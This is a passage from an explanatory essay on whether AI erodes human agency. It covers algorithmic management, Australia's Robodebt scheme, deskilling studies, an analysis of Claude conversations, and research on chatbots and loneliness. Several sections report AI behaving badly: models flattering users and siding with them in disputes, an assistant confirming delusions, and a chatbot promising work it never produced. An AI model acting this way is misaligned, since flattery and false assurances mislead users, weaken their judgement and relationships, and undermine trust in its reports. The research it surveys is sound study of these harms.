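That difference is real, but it appears only when nobody is left who could object. An office that cuts its caseworkers from a hundred to ten and gives them stricter rules is just continuing a familiar trend. How often people object successfully while they are still there also matters, and the record on that is mixed.

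### How many people algorithms already manage

The second objection requires evidence of present harm, and work is a natural place to look. Algorithmic management is software that does part of a manager's job, such as setting shifts, timing tasks or scoring performance. In an OECD survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers, 90% of those in the United States said their firms used at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan.

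Those figures are based on a very broad definition, so they don't show that software runs most workplaces. A firm counts if it uses just one tool, even if that tool only records hours and doesn't use AI. Only 14% of firms across the six countries used software to sanction poor performance.

Surveys of workers give a better idea of how many people are affected. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) ran one in 2024 and 2025, with a sample of 70,316 people from every EU country, according to Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace*. Algorithmic management affected about a quarter of workers, according to Digital Watch's *Most EU workers now rely on digital tools and AI*, and 37% said their employer tracked their working hours. Desmarais (2025) also reports one in four, from a separate study for the Commission, but as a share of workplaces rather than workers.

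Workers managed by software don't necessarily lose agency, since human supervisors can be arbitrary too. But the OECD's survey answers suggest control may be moving from workers to managers. Of the managers who used the tools, 60% said their decisions had improved, partly because they had more autonomy. But 28% said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, and 27% said they couldn't follow the software's logic. A warehouse worker who loses shifts for a reason her manager can't explain is in much the same position as the woman whose bank refused her a loan.

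### Robodebt

The clearest case of harm comes from Australia, where the government used software to demand money from hundreds of thousands of people who often didn't owe it. Australians on benefits reported their income every fortnight, which determined their payment for that fortnight. The tax office held annual totals. For years the welfare agency had compared the two records and had staff investigate suspicious differences, often by contacting employers. Robodebt, a scheme the government piloted in 2015 and expanded in 2016, used software to divide a person's annual income by 26 and treat the result as their income in every fortnight.

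Suppose a student works full time for 13 fortnights and earns A$26,000. She then claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights and correctly reports that she earned nothing in them. The software assigns her A$1,000 for every fortnight of the year, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000.

The agency then asked her to explain the difference. If she never saw the letter, or couldn't find payslips that might be several years old, the agency used the average to calculate a debt. It could recover the debt from her benefits or her tax refund, or send debt collectors. The burden of proving whether she owed money had shifted from the agency to her. Because each case needed so little staff time, the agency went from about 20,000 reviews a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

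Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that this kind of averaging didn't comply with the law. Compliance officers told their managers that the debts were wrong. From 2017, members of an administrative tribunal rejected debts based on averaging, but the agency neither appealed nor changed its practice. The government conceded that such a debt was unlawful only in November 2019, when a case reached the Federal Court. In 2020 it agreed to refund about A$721 million on 470,000 debts. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the agency pursued them for debts. In 2023 the commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

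Robodebt fits both objections. Its algorithm was a division by 26, which is hardly artificial intelligence, and officials continued the scheme after they had been warned, which looks like an old-fashioned bureaucratic failure. But the software also removed a limit on how many false debts the system could produce, because an employee no longer had to look at each case. This supports Kulveit and colleagues' point that institutions are safer when they need people. It also shows how weak that protection can be, since the people who objected from the inside didn't stop the scheme.

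Tribunal members, journalists, legal aid lawyers and a court eventually stopped it, but this took more than three years. They could succeed because the calculation was simple enough to explain in a sentence. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal was harder to work out. The tax authority used a self-learning model to select claims for checks, and wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents. But even there, much of the harm came from officials' harsh reading of the law, under which a small error could cost a family its whole year's benefit.

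### Damage that no single check would find

Robodebt was one system with identifiable victims, but Vladimír Šucha of the European University Institute worries about systems that each look harmless. *The silent accumulation* (Šucha, 2026) compares them to lead, which regulators once considered safe in small amounts. The EU's AI Act sorts systems by their individual risk. A recommendation engine will usually count as low-risk, as will the dozens of others that the same person uses.

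He says the effects could add together, amplify one another, or stay negligible until exposure passes some threshold. He is mainly concerned with how this affects attention, emotional control, relationships, decision-making and identity, but the problem is easier to see with automated decisions about people. Suppose ten systems screen everyone for jobs, flats, loans and benefits, and each wrongly rejects 3% of people. If the errors are independent, 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26% of people, will be wrongly rejected at least once. If all ten systems make the same errors because they rely on the same flawed data, only 3% of people will be wrongly rejected, but by all ten systems. In both cases, an auditor who checked one system at a time would find that it wrongly rejects a tolerable 3% of people.

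AI systems can also influence one another. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes a hypothetical scenario in which AI agents that handle social welfare end up with an implicit form of social scoring. Nobody has documented this in a real welfare system.

Šucha's paper also presents a theory. He separates what experiments have found from what he suspects, and admits that the evidence on attention is mostly correlational, with small to moderate effects. He also says that his worry about dependence would weaken if people who delegate heavily in one area still decided just as well in others. He gives a good reason why regulators might miss cumulative harm, but no evidence that such harm is happening.

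### What this means for acting early

If the decline has older causes, rules for AI may be the wrong place to start. Suppose a country's institutions score 100, can no longer correct themselves below 60, and lose two points a year, one to older causes and one to AI. They would reach 60 in 20 years, or in 40 if either cause were removed. If AI is instead only an accelerant, doubling the effect of the older causes but doing nothing alone, removing it would still give the country 40 years, but removing the older causes would stop the decline completely.

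People who think AI speeds up democratic decline rather than causing it have a strong reason to work first on independent courts, press freedom and limits on presidents. This assumes they can succeed, and two decades of falling democracy scores are not encouraging. If their efforts stall, slowing AI would at least give them more time.

If the damage has already begun, the urgency of acting depends on how far it has gone. Suppose a benefits office loses 15% of its experienced caseworkers a year after automating, must keep at least a third of them, and needs three years to bring in a new rule. If it automated three years ago, it has about nine months left to start work on the rule. If it automated five years ago, the rule would come too late, because only about 27% of the caseworkers would remain when it took effect. The office would then do more good by spending its money on training new staff.

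The complaint about distraction is fair for some work. Research on how a state might behave in 2050 doesn't help someone with a false debt today. But much of what would help that person now would also limit later harm. Requiring an official to check each debt before the agency demanded payment would have prevented most of the harm from Robodebt and kept officials practised at checking debts. The legal scholars Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey, who think AI already damages institutions, are natural allies of people who fear worse to come.

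### Telling AI apart from the older trend

National democracy scores can't isolate AI's contribution. Chatbots reached most of the world within a few months, so there are few countries without them to use as a comparison, and other events affect the scores far more than any effect AI may have. When the score for Western Europe and North America fell sharply in 2025, Nord and colleagues attributed the drop mainly to the concentration of power in the US presidency.

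Smaller units are more promising, because they adopt AI at different times. Suppose a welfare ministry tests its caseworkers without software on sample claims, before any office has AI and again three years later. In offices that adopted AI, the share of correct decisions falls from 90% to 72%. In offices that didn't, it falls from 90% to 82%, perhaps because experienced staff are retiring everywhere. The older trend would account for 8 points of the loss and AI for the other 10. This works only if both groups would have declined equally without AI, but offices that were already short of skilled staff may well be the first to automate. The ministry could address this by drawing lots to decide which offices get the software first.

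Collective agency is harder to measure. One reader of Gelman's exchange with Enns suggested using referendums in Switzerland, where voters can overturn laws that parliament has passed. A growing number of overturned laws, especially if poorer voters were responsible, would suggest that parliament was drifting away from the public. The records go back to well before AI, but they still wouldn't show that AI was the reason for the drift.

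To measure effects on individuals, Šucha proposes up to three years of baseline monitoring in groups with different exposure to AI, using standard tests of attention and decision-making. He accepts that the case for intensive regulation would weaken if exposure didn't predict test scores. He also suggests simulating artificial populations to avoid waiting decades for results, but a simulation can only show what follows from its designers' assumptions about AI's effects, which are in dispute. The monitoring has to start while groups still differ in their exposure. According to the JRC, a third of EU workers already use AI for their work, and the number is rising rapidly.

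## Evidence on individual judgement and skill

The studies so far are much shorter than the three years of monitoring that Šucha proposes, and many experiments lasted only an hour or two. They can still show whether people accept wrong answers from AI, whether they learn less when it helps them, and whether experienced professionals get worse at working without it.

### Accepting wrong answers

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from offloading, in which people hand over a limited task, such as a sum, but keep thinking about the problem themselves.

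The participants answered seven questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult an AI assistant as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, always with a short explanation.

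People who worked alone got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with the assistant got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half the questions. When they did, they gave its answer 93% of the time if it was right and 80% of the time if it was wrong. They also rated their confidence higher, at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for those who worked alone.

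The 80% figure overstates the assistant's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a fairer measure. People asked for help on only about half the questions, so if the assistant made no difference to the others, accuracy fell by about 27 percentage points on the questions where they asked, which is still a large effect.

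In the same data, people with the assistant got about 51% right overall, more than those who worked alone, even though about half of the assistant's answers were wrong. At these rates, an assistant that was right more than about 36% of the time would raise people's average score. Chatbots are right far more often than that on such puzzles, so going along with them is often sensible, though it is risky when the AI is wrong and nobody notices.

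In another experiment, with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and found out immediately whether they were right. They rejected the assistant's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. Shaw and Nave conclude that incentives and feedback reduce cognitive surrender. But the rewarded participants also did much better on a question they had to answer without the assistant.

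| | Correct when working alone | Correct when the AI was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rewards or feedback | 42.4% | 30.7% | 11.7 points |
| Rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 45.5% | 18.7 points |

So the rewards made people think harder, but wrong advice hurt their performance at least as much as before, compared with working alone. Each person answered only one question alone, so these differences are imprecise. Similarly, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (July 2026) reports this effect even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate.

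The main weakness of Shaw and Nave's experiments is that they used one kind of short puzzle, with little at stake, in a single sitting. The trial by Herdagdelen and colleagues, in which data analysts mostly adopted their AI agent's preferences, suggests that deference isn't confined to puzzles. Neither study shows that people become more deferential the longer they use AI.

### Doctors before and after AI

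Most of the evidence on lost skill comes from people learning something new. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is a study of 19 doctors who already had the skill. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

Four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies, and used it on some days but not others. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all performed without AI. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell by 6 percentage points, from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points). If the patients were comparable, doctors missed adenomas in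 about six more of every hundred people.

The comparison has no control group of centres without AI, and the centres' workload rose at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between two periods of about the same length. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but that can't rule out either explanation.

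The results with AI switched on give another reason for doubt. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% before they had AI. Yet a review of 20 randomised trials found that AI raises detection by about eight percentage points. If lost skill explains the whole decline, the doctors got so much worse that even AI couldn't bring them back to their old level. A change in patients or workload would explain it at least as well. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the earlier trials exaggerated AI's benefit, because exposure to AI had already weakened the unaided performance used for comparison.

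Even if AI caused the decline, "deskilling" may be the wrong word, because it would be strange for doctors to lose in three months an ability they had built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. That would be a problem of attention, and a clinic might fix it differently from a loss of skill. The number of advanced adenomas detected, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, said only that these data "might potentially indicate" deskilling.

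### Learning with an AI that can do the work

Random assignment removes many of these problems. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some Turkish high-school students GPT-4 while they practised mathematics, and gave others no AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that, in this trial of about a thousand students, those with GPT-4 did 48% better on the practice problems but 17% worse on a later exam without it. The 17% is relative, so a student who would otherwise have scored 60 would have scored about 50.

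A third group used a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions, which largely removed the harm. This suggests that the plain chatbot did the students' thinking for them. But *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* points out that trials like this control which tool people get, not how they think while using it, and that researchers only partly observe what people do with the tool. The exam also tested the effect of a short period of practice, not years of schooling with a chatbot.

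Anthropic's coding experiment gives a closer look at what people did. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used AI averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The effect was fairly large, at 0.74 standard deviations. (The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is nearer 15 percentage points than 17.)

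The AI group didn't finish significantly faster. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code, although Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned that comparison. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone.

From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

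| What the programmers did | Number | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had AI write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had AI repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had AI write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
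| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The 12 programmers in the last three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as those without AI. The 12 in the first three rows averaged about 33%. The programmers chose their own approach, and the more able or curious ones may have asked more questions, so the difference doesn't establish that AI does no harm to people who ask it for explanations. With groups this small, a few individuals could also account for much of the difference.

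The instructions and pay may have mattered too. Shen and Tamkin told people to work as fast as they could and paid everyone $150 regardless of their quiz scores, so participants had little reason to learn. Some were also reluctant to work without AI. In an early pilot, 35% of those assigned to work without it used it anyway, and about a quarter still did when the researchers gave clearer instructions.

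### When AI helps people learn

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite in a trial with 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. Half could use any AI tool, and about 70% of them did. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, students who had been allowed to use it scored 63.5% and the others scored 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 percentage points ahead, or about a fifth of a standard deviation, and they wrote somewhat better essays without help.

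Contractor and Reyes used an ordinary chatbot, so a special tutoring design can't explain the difference from Bastani's result. Their students knew that learning was the main task and were paid according to how well they did. Most used the AI to explain concepts. About 9% of the AI users mainly had it do the work for them. They wrote better essays in the first session, but the improvement didn't carry over to the second. This group was probably fewer than ten people, and they too chose how to use the AI. The first test had only five questions, and the average gain was about a third of a question.

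The experiment also gave both groups the same amount of time, whereas a student at home can stop as soon as the assignment is finished. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that generative AI reduced the time students spent on maths problems and how much they learned from them. Both results can be true. If AI made each hour of study 10% more productive but students studied 30% less, they would learn 23% less (1.1 × 0.7 = 0.77).

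In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an August experiment with logic puzzles, people asked for AI help more often when it was easier to get. Those who asked did worse once the help was taken away, although weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask. If easier help generally leads people to rely on it more and learn less, results from 2025 chatbots may understate the harm from newer systems that people can leave to finish a whole task.

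AI can also give people more practice. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes an empathy trial in which 968 people practised comforting others while an AI judged and guided them. They improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures. *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026) found that students who had practised with an AI tool scored 67.6% on a business plan, against 60.5% for those who hadn't. That trial had only 16 students in its comparison group, and the result was barely significant (p = 0.047). In both trials people did the work themselves and the AI helped them practise, which is almost the opposite of having it write their code.

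The results at work are also mixed. Contractor and Reyes cite a study in which senior patent lawyers did better work on their own after using an AI drafting assistant, while junior ones didn't. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found a similar split among 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website. Users whose practice records showed more of the pattern that the study associates with AI generally improved more slowly, except those who had qualified for elite contests. The study is observational, so stronger programmers may just use AI differently. Still, it would be bad if AI helped experts while weakening the training of their successors.

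### What people do with Claude

Experiments can't show how often people hand over their judgement in ordinary life. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of it in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also wrote the gradual disempowerment paper with Kulveit.

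They call a person disempowered in a situation if their beliefs are false, or if their judgements or actions don't fit their own values. A transcript rarely shows someone's values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. An AI model rated this potential in each relevant conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had written.

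| What could go wrong | Example of a severe case | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Judgements that aren't the user's own | The user trusts only Claude on moral questions | 0.01% to 0.076% | None found |
| Actions that don't fit the user's values | The user hands over many personal decisions | 0.01% to 0.076% | 0.018% |

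These rates are low, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases of the first kind among them. The rate for moderate and severe cases together was about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% for those about health or society, and below 1% for those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. Most people who ask Claude for help with code face little risk of this kind, though they might still learn less about coding.

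In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were well below average where users had acted against their own values, since many of these users expressed regret. But users who had adopted false beliefs rated their conversations more highly than average. User ratings can therefore reveal some of the harm, but not harm that users fail to notice.

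The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started to leave ratings.

All these rates are rough. The AI model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and calling a mild case moderate still counts as within one level. Severe cases are so rare that even a few mistakes per 10,000 conversations could account for many of them. Other cases may be missed, because someone who sends a message and regrets it may never come back to tell Claude. The study covers only one company's chatbot. It also considers each conversation by itself, so it can't show whether anyone's judgement got worse over time.

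### People who feel more capable

Many regular users say AI has given them more control over their lives. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, July 2026) followed 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore who used chatbots every day. The researchers collected diaries, interviewed participants and observed them at home and at work between April and June 2025.

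People most often reported feeling more able to shape their lives. A parent in Singapore learned enough about support for autistic children to judge whether the clinicians knew their subject. Rhonda, an American business owner, was using a chatbot that said it would make her a presentation for investors, then failed to produce it ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it, partly because AI had helped her recognise spiritual abuse and escape a religious cult. Beacock and colleagues conclude that such perceived gains often influence how people use AI more than errors do.

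Some of these gains are clearly real, and leaving a cult is a very strong example of individual agency. But the study had no comparison group, and it recruited only daily users, so it left out people who had tried chatbots and given up. Several of the researchers also work for Google, which makes a chatbot. Users' feeling that they are more capable is weak evidence that they are, because Shaw and Nave's participants became more confident with an assistant that was wrong about half the time.

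Some participants had doubts of their own. Travis, who used AI for data analysis, had to stop himself from asking a chatbot to do a simple sum. Participants also reported fewer gains in dealing with large institutions than in other parts of their lives. Elsa, a German actor and support worker, felt powerless over what AI would do to society.

People with unstable lives reported the largest gains and used AI more freely in sensitive matters. Sharma and colleagues found that disempowerment potential was more common when users were vulnerable, so the people who benefit most from chatbots may also be the most at risk from them.

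### Testing the assistant

Developers often train assistants partly on the answers that people prefer, which could make the assistants more disempowering if people like being told what to do. Sharma and colleagues tested this on 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, using a model that Anthropic had trained to score answers for being helpful, honest and harmless. Picking the answers that the model scored highest did not much change how common disempowering answers were. This kind of training may therefore not cause the problem, but it doesn't solve it.

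HumanAgencyBench, which Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a test of whether an assistant supports its users' agency. AI models write messages from imaginary users and then grade the assistant's replies. The test covers six behaviours:

- asking for clarification when a request leaves out something important
- avoiding attempts to manipulate the user's values
- correcting misinformation
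- leaving important decisions to the user
- encouraging the user to learn
- keeping appropriate social boundaries

Sturgeon and colleagues found that AI models gave low to moderate support for human agency, with large differences between developers. More capable models weren't consistently better. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding manipulation of values, so it helps to look at the six scores separately. The models they tested are now old.

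The test has no human participants, so it measures how an assistant behaves, not its effect on the user. Some of the behaviours could even hinder the user. For example, the woman who was refused a loan may want a finished letter to the bank rather than a lesson in writing one. A high score would be more convincing if researchers also showed that people who use high-scoring assistants make better decisions or notice more mistakes.

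### Losing a skill or losing the ability to check

People can lose a skill without losing agency. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. If the device takes them where they want to go, they have lost little that matters. Much the same is true of a programmer who forgets the exact syntax of a command.

Losing a skill matters more when people need it to notice that a machine is wrong. Anthropic says it ran its coding experiment partly because people will still have to catch errors and oversee AI where the stakes are high. Checking doesn't always take the same skill as doing the work. A driver can tell from a road sign that the GPS is wrong without knowing how to navigate by the stars. But a doctor has to spot an adenoma that the AI missed without help, because nothing else on the screen will warn them.

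Most of the experiments on learning measure how well people work alone, which is relevant to how well they can check an AI's work but doesn't measure it directly. The polyp study likewise shows what doctors found with the AI switched off, not whether they could tell when it was wrong. Shen and Tamkin's questions about faulty code come closer, because anyone who reviews code written by AI has to find its errors. But their participants were learning a new library, so the result shows that they failed to gain the ability, not that they lost it.

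Shaw and Nave directly measured whether people rejected wrong answers. People working alone got almost half the questions right, so many of the participants could probably have found the right answer. They failed to use an ability they still had, which is easier to fix than the loss of that ability.

None of these studies tests whether people can refuse a machine's advice when their job depends on accepting it. A caseworker may see that the software is wrong but have only four minutes per claim and a manager who counts every override against her. A benefits office could test this by adding claims with known errors to its caseworkers' normal workload, once before it automates and every year afterwards. It should count how many errors they catch and how many of the decisions then change.

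## Evidence on social ties and shared facts

A caseworker who doubts her software can ask a colleague, which gets her a second opinion and helps the two of them get to know each other a little better. If she asks a chatbot instead, the answer may well be better, but she and her colleague don't have that conversation. Julia Freeland Fisher of the Clayton Christensen Institute, who studies human connection, describes this worry in Imagining the Digital Future's *Heart & Soul*, a chapter of essays from the Elon canvassing. She thinks AI could weaken people's ties both by offering companions to the lonely and by giving everyone "on-demand help that outcompetes human help". Researchers have tested both ideas, mostly in studies lasting a few weeks.

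### A month of daily conversations

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they chose.

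These assignments made little difference to loneliness. On a scale from 1 to 4, people who used either voice ended up only 0.03 to 0.04 lower than those who typed, and people given personal topics ended up 0.03 higher than those who chose freely. More worrying, people who chose to spend more time with the chatbot were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot emotionally, even after adjusting for where they started. But the researchers didn't assign how much time people spent, so something else could explain the link. Someone whose partner leaves in the second week, for example, may become lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more. Most people also used it little, with an average of about five minutes a day and 28 for the heaviest user.

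Even the comparisons between randomly assigned groups are imperfect, because Fang and colleagues adjusted for the time people spent, and the expressive voice itself made people talk longer (6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text). Adjusting for time means comparing typical users of the expressive voice with unusually keen text users, which partly undoes the random assignment. And because everyone in the trial used a chatbot, the small average fall in loneliness over the month could be due to the season rather than the chatbots.

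### Companions and strangers

Some studies find that AI companions reduce loneliness. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas and colleagues, 2024) measured loneliness before and after daily sessions with a chatbot. It averaged 36.6 points before a session and fell by about 7.6 points during it. In a trial of the wellness app Flourish, reported in *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), students became less lonely over the semester with or without the app, but those who had it improved faster.

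Relief after a conversation may not last, though. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activations to vary its manner from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. The warm versions lifted people's mood more, but this advantage shrank over the weeks. After a month, people with warm versions were no less lonely or better connected than people with cold ones. The estimated difference was 0.04 standard deviations (confidence interval −0.02 to 0.10), so any lasting benefit was small.

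Attachment still grew, and sadness at the end of conversations was 6 points higher on a 100-point scale with the warm versions. Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who came to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern they associate with dependence. Compared with a cold model that discussed politics, a warm model that discussed emotional matters produced one extra case of this pattern for every 11 people.

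In a trial at the University of British Columbia, Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues had 296 first-semester students text a randomly chosen fellow student, talk to a supportive chatbot or write one sentence in a journal every day for two weeks. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). The reduction was about 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Students therefore miss out on this benefit if they talk to the chatbot instead of texting a classmate, but not if they would otherwise have spent the evening alone.

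Studies that follow people for a year can't settle whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries. On a single question about emotional isolation, greater social use of chatbots predicted greater loneliness later. On a broader and more stable measure, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict a loss of connection.

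In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) followed users of Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, friends or partners. People who engaged more with these companions spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The estimated effect through this route is tiny, with well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower for each standard deviation increase in engagement. Zhang and colleagues measured engagement and in-person contact in the same follow-up survey, so people may have turned to the chatbot because they were already seeing less of their friends. Only 439 of the original 1,182 users answered that survey.

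### Two weeks without AI

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Fisher's other worry, about help, in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They paid 625 American ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants, with 306 chosen at random to abstain for two weeks and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked the common services. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly to get things done, and only 3.2% of the topics in their conversations were relationships or personal reflection.

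Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. Participants in that group also met others in person more often and felt better supported, while their working hours didn't change significantly. Some asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues. However, only 7.7% of the group's written answers explicitly mentioned turning to people for what they would have asked an AI. Two weeks after the experiment, when everyone could use AI again, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

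A difference of 0.10 is small. It would put the average member of the two-week group at about the 46th percentile for loneliness in the one-day group, instead of the 50th. The estimate is also imprecise, because Zhao and colleagues had planned the sample to detect an effect three times as large. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group, who could earn a bonus of $80 rather than $5.71. If contented people in the one-day group were more likely to drop out, abstaining would look better than it was. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for the uneven drop-out and got similar results, but such adjustments can use only what the researchers measured.

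People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more from giving it up, perhaps because they had got out of the habit of asking anyone else. People who used it for longer each day did not benefit more, which is a little surprising if AI replaces human help.

The trial is still the best evidence for Fisher's worry about help, because it randomly varied access among people who already relied on AI. It suggests that an AI tool can leave people a bit lonelier even if they never treat it as a friend.

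### Flattery after a quarrel

Friendships also depend on people making up after they fall out. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, AI's tendency to agree with or flatter users too much. They tested 11 AI models on 2,000 Reddit forum posts in which readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases.

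Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, people imagined being in such a dispute and read either a flattering or a critical reply. The flattering reply made them 28% less willing to apologise or repair the relationship in one experiment, and 21% in the other. Whether they thought the reply came from a person or an AI made no significant difference. In the third, 800 people discussed one of their own real quarrels with a chatbot, and those given a flattering one were 10% less willing to make amends, or about half a point on a seven-point scale.

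The 10% figure is the most realistic, but it comes from comparing a flattering chatbot with a disapproving one. Without a neutral chatbot, we can't tell how much of the gap came from the flattery and how much from the criticism. The researchers also couldn't know who was at fault in the real quarrels, so some of the people who decided not to apologise may have been right. And they measured only what people intended to do, not whether they did it.

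For *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied 1,364 American adults who, over three weeks, either discussed personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI or had no AI. People with the flattering AI rated their satisfaction with real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. They spent just as much time with others, but by the end they were almost as inclined to ask the AI for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), which draws partly on the trial by Fang and colleagues, likewise reports that emotional support from AI shifts people's preferences even when they didn't choose it.

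People like being flattered, so competition between developers may not fix this. When Ibrahim and colleagues let another 500 people try all three styles, 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering AI. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best.

### How a town could lose its shared facts

Suppose a town's benefits office wrongly stops payments to forty families. Residents used to read about such things in the local paper, but now they ask their chatbots. A man who has often complained about the council learns about the errors from his chatbot. His neighbour, who has often complained about taxes, learns from hers how much the new software saves. Both answers are accurate, but neither neighbour knows what the other was told, as they would if they had read the same front page.

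Then someone uses AI to fake a recording of the office manager mocking claimants. It spreads quickly until the paper exposes it. A month later a real recording appears, in which she admits she knew about the errors. She says this one is fake too, and many residents believe her. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the advantage she gains the "liar's dividend". As people learn how good fakes have become, real evidence gets easier to dismiss.

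Researchers have measured parts of this process.

In 2024, Alexander Diel and colleagues pooled 56 papers with more than 86,000 participants and found that people correctly told real from synthetic media about 55% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Suppose one in five recordings like the manager's is fake, and people judge both real and fake ones correctly 55% of the time. Then 83% of the recordings they judge to be real are real, but so are 77% of those they judge to be fake. Looking harder barely helps, so residents have to rely on someone they trust to check the recording.

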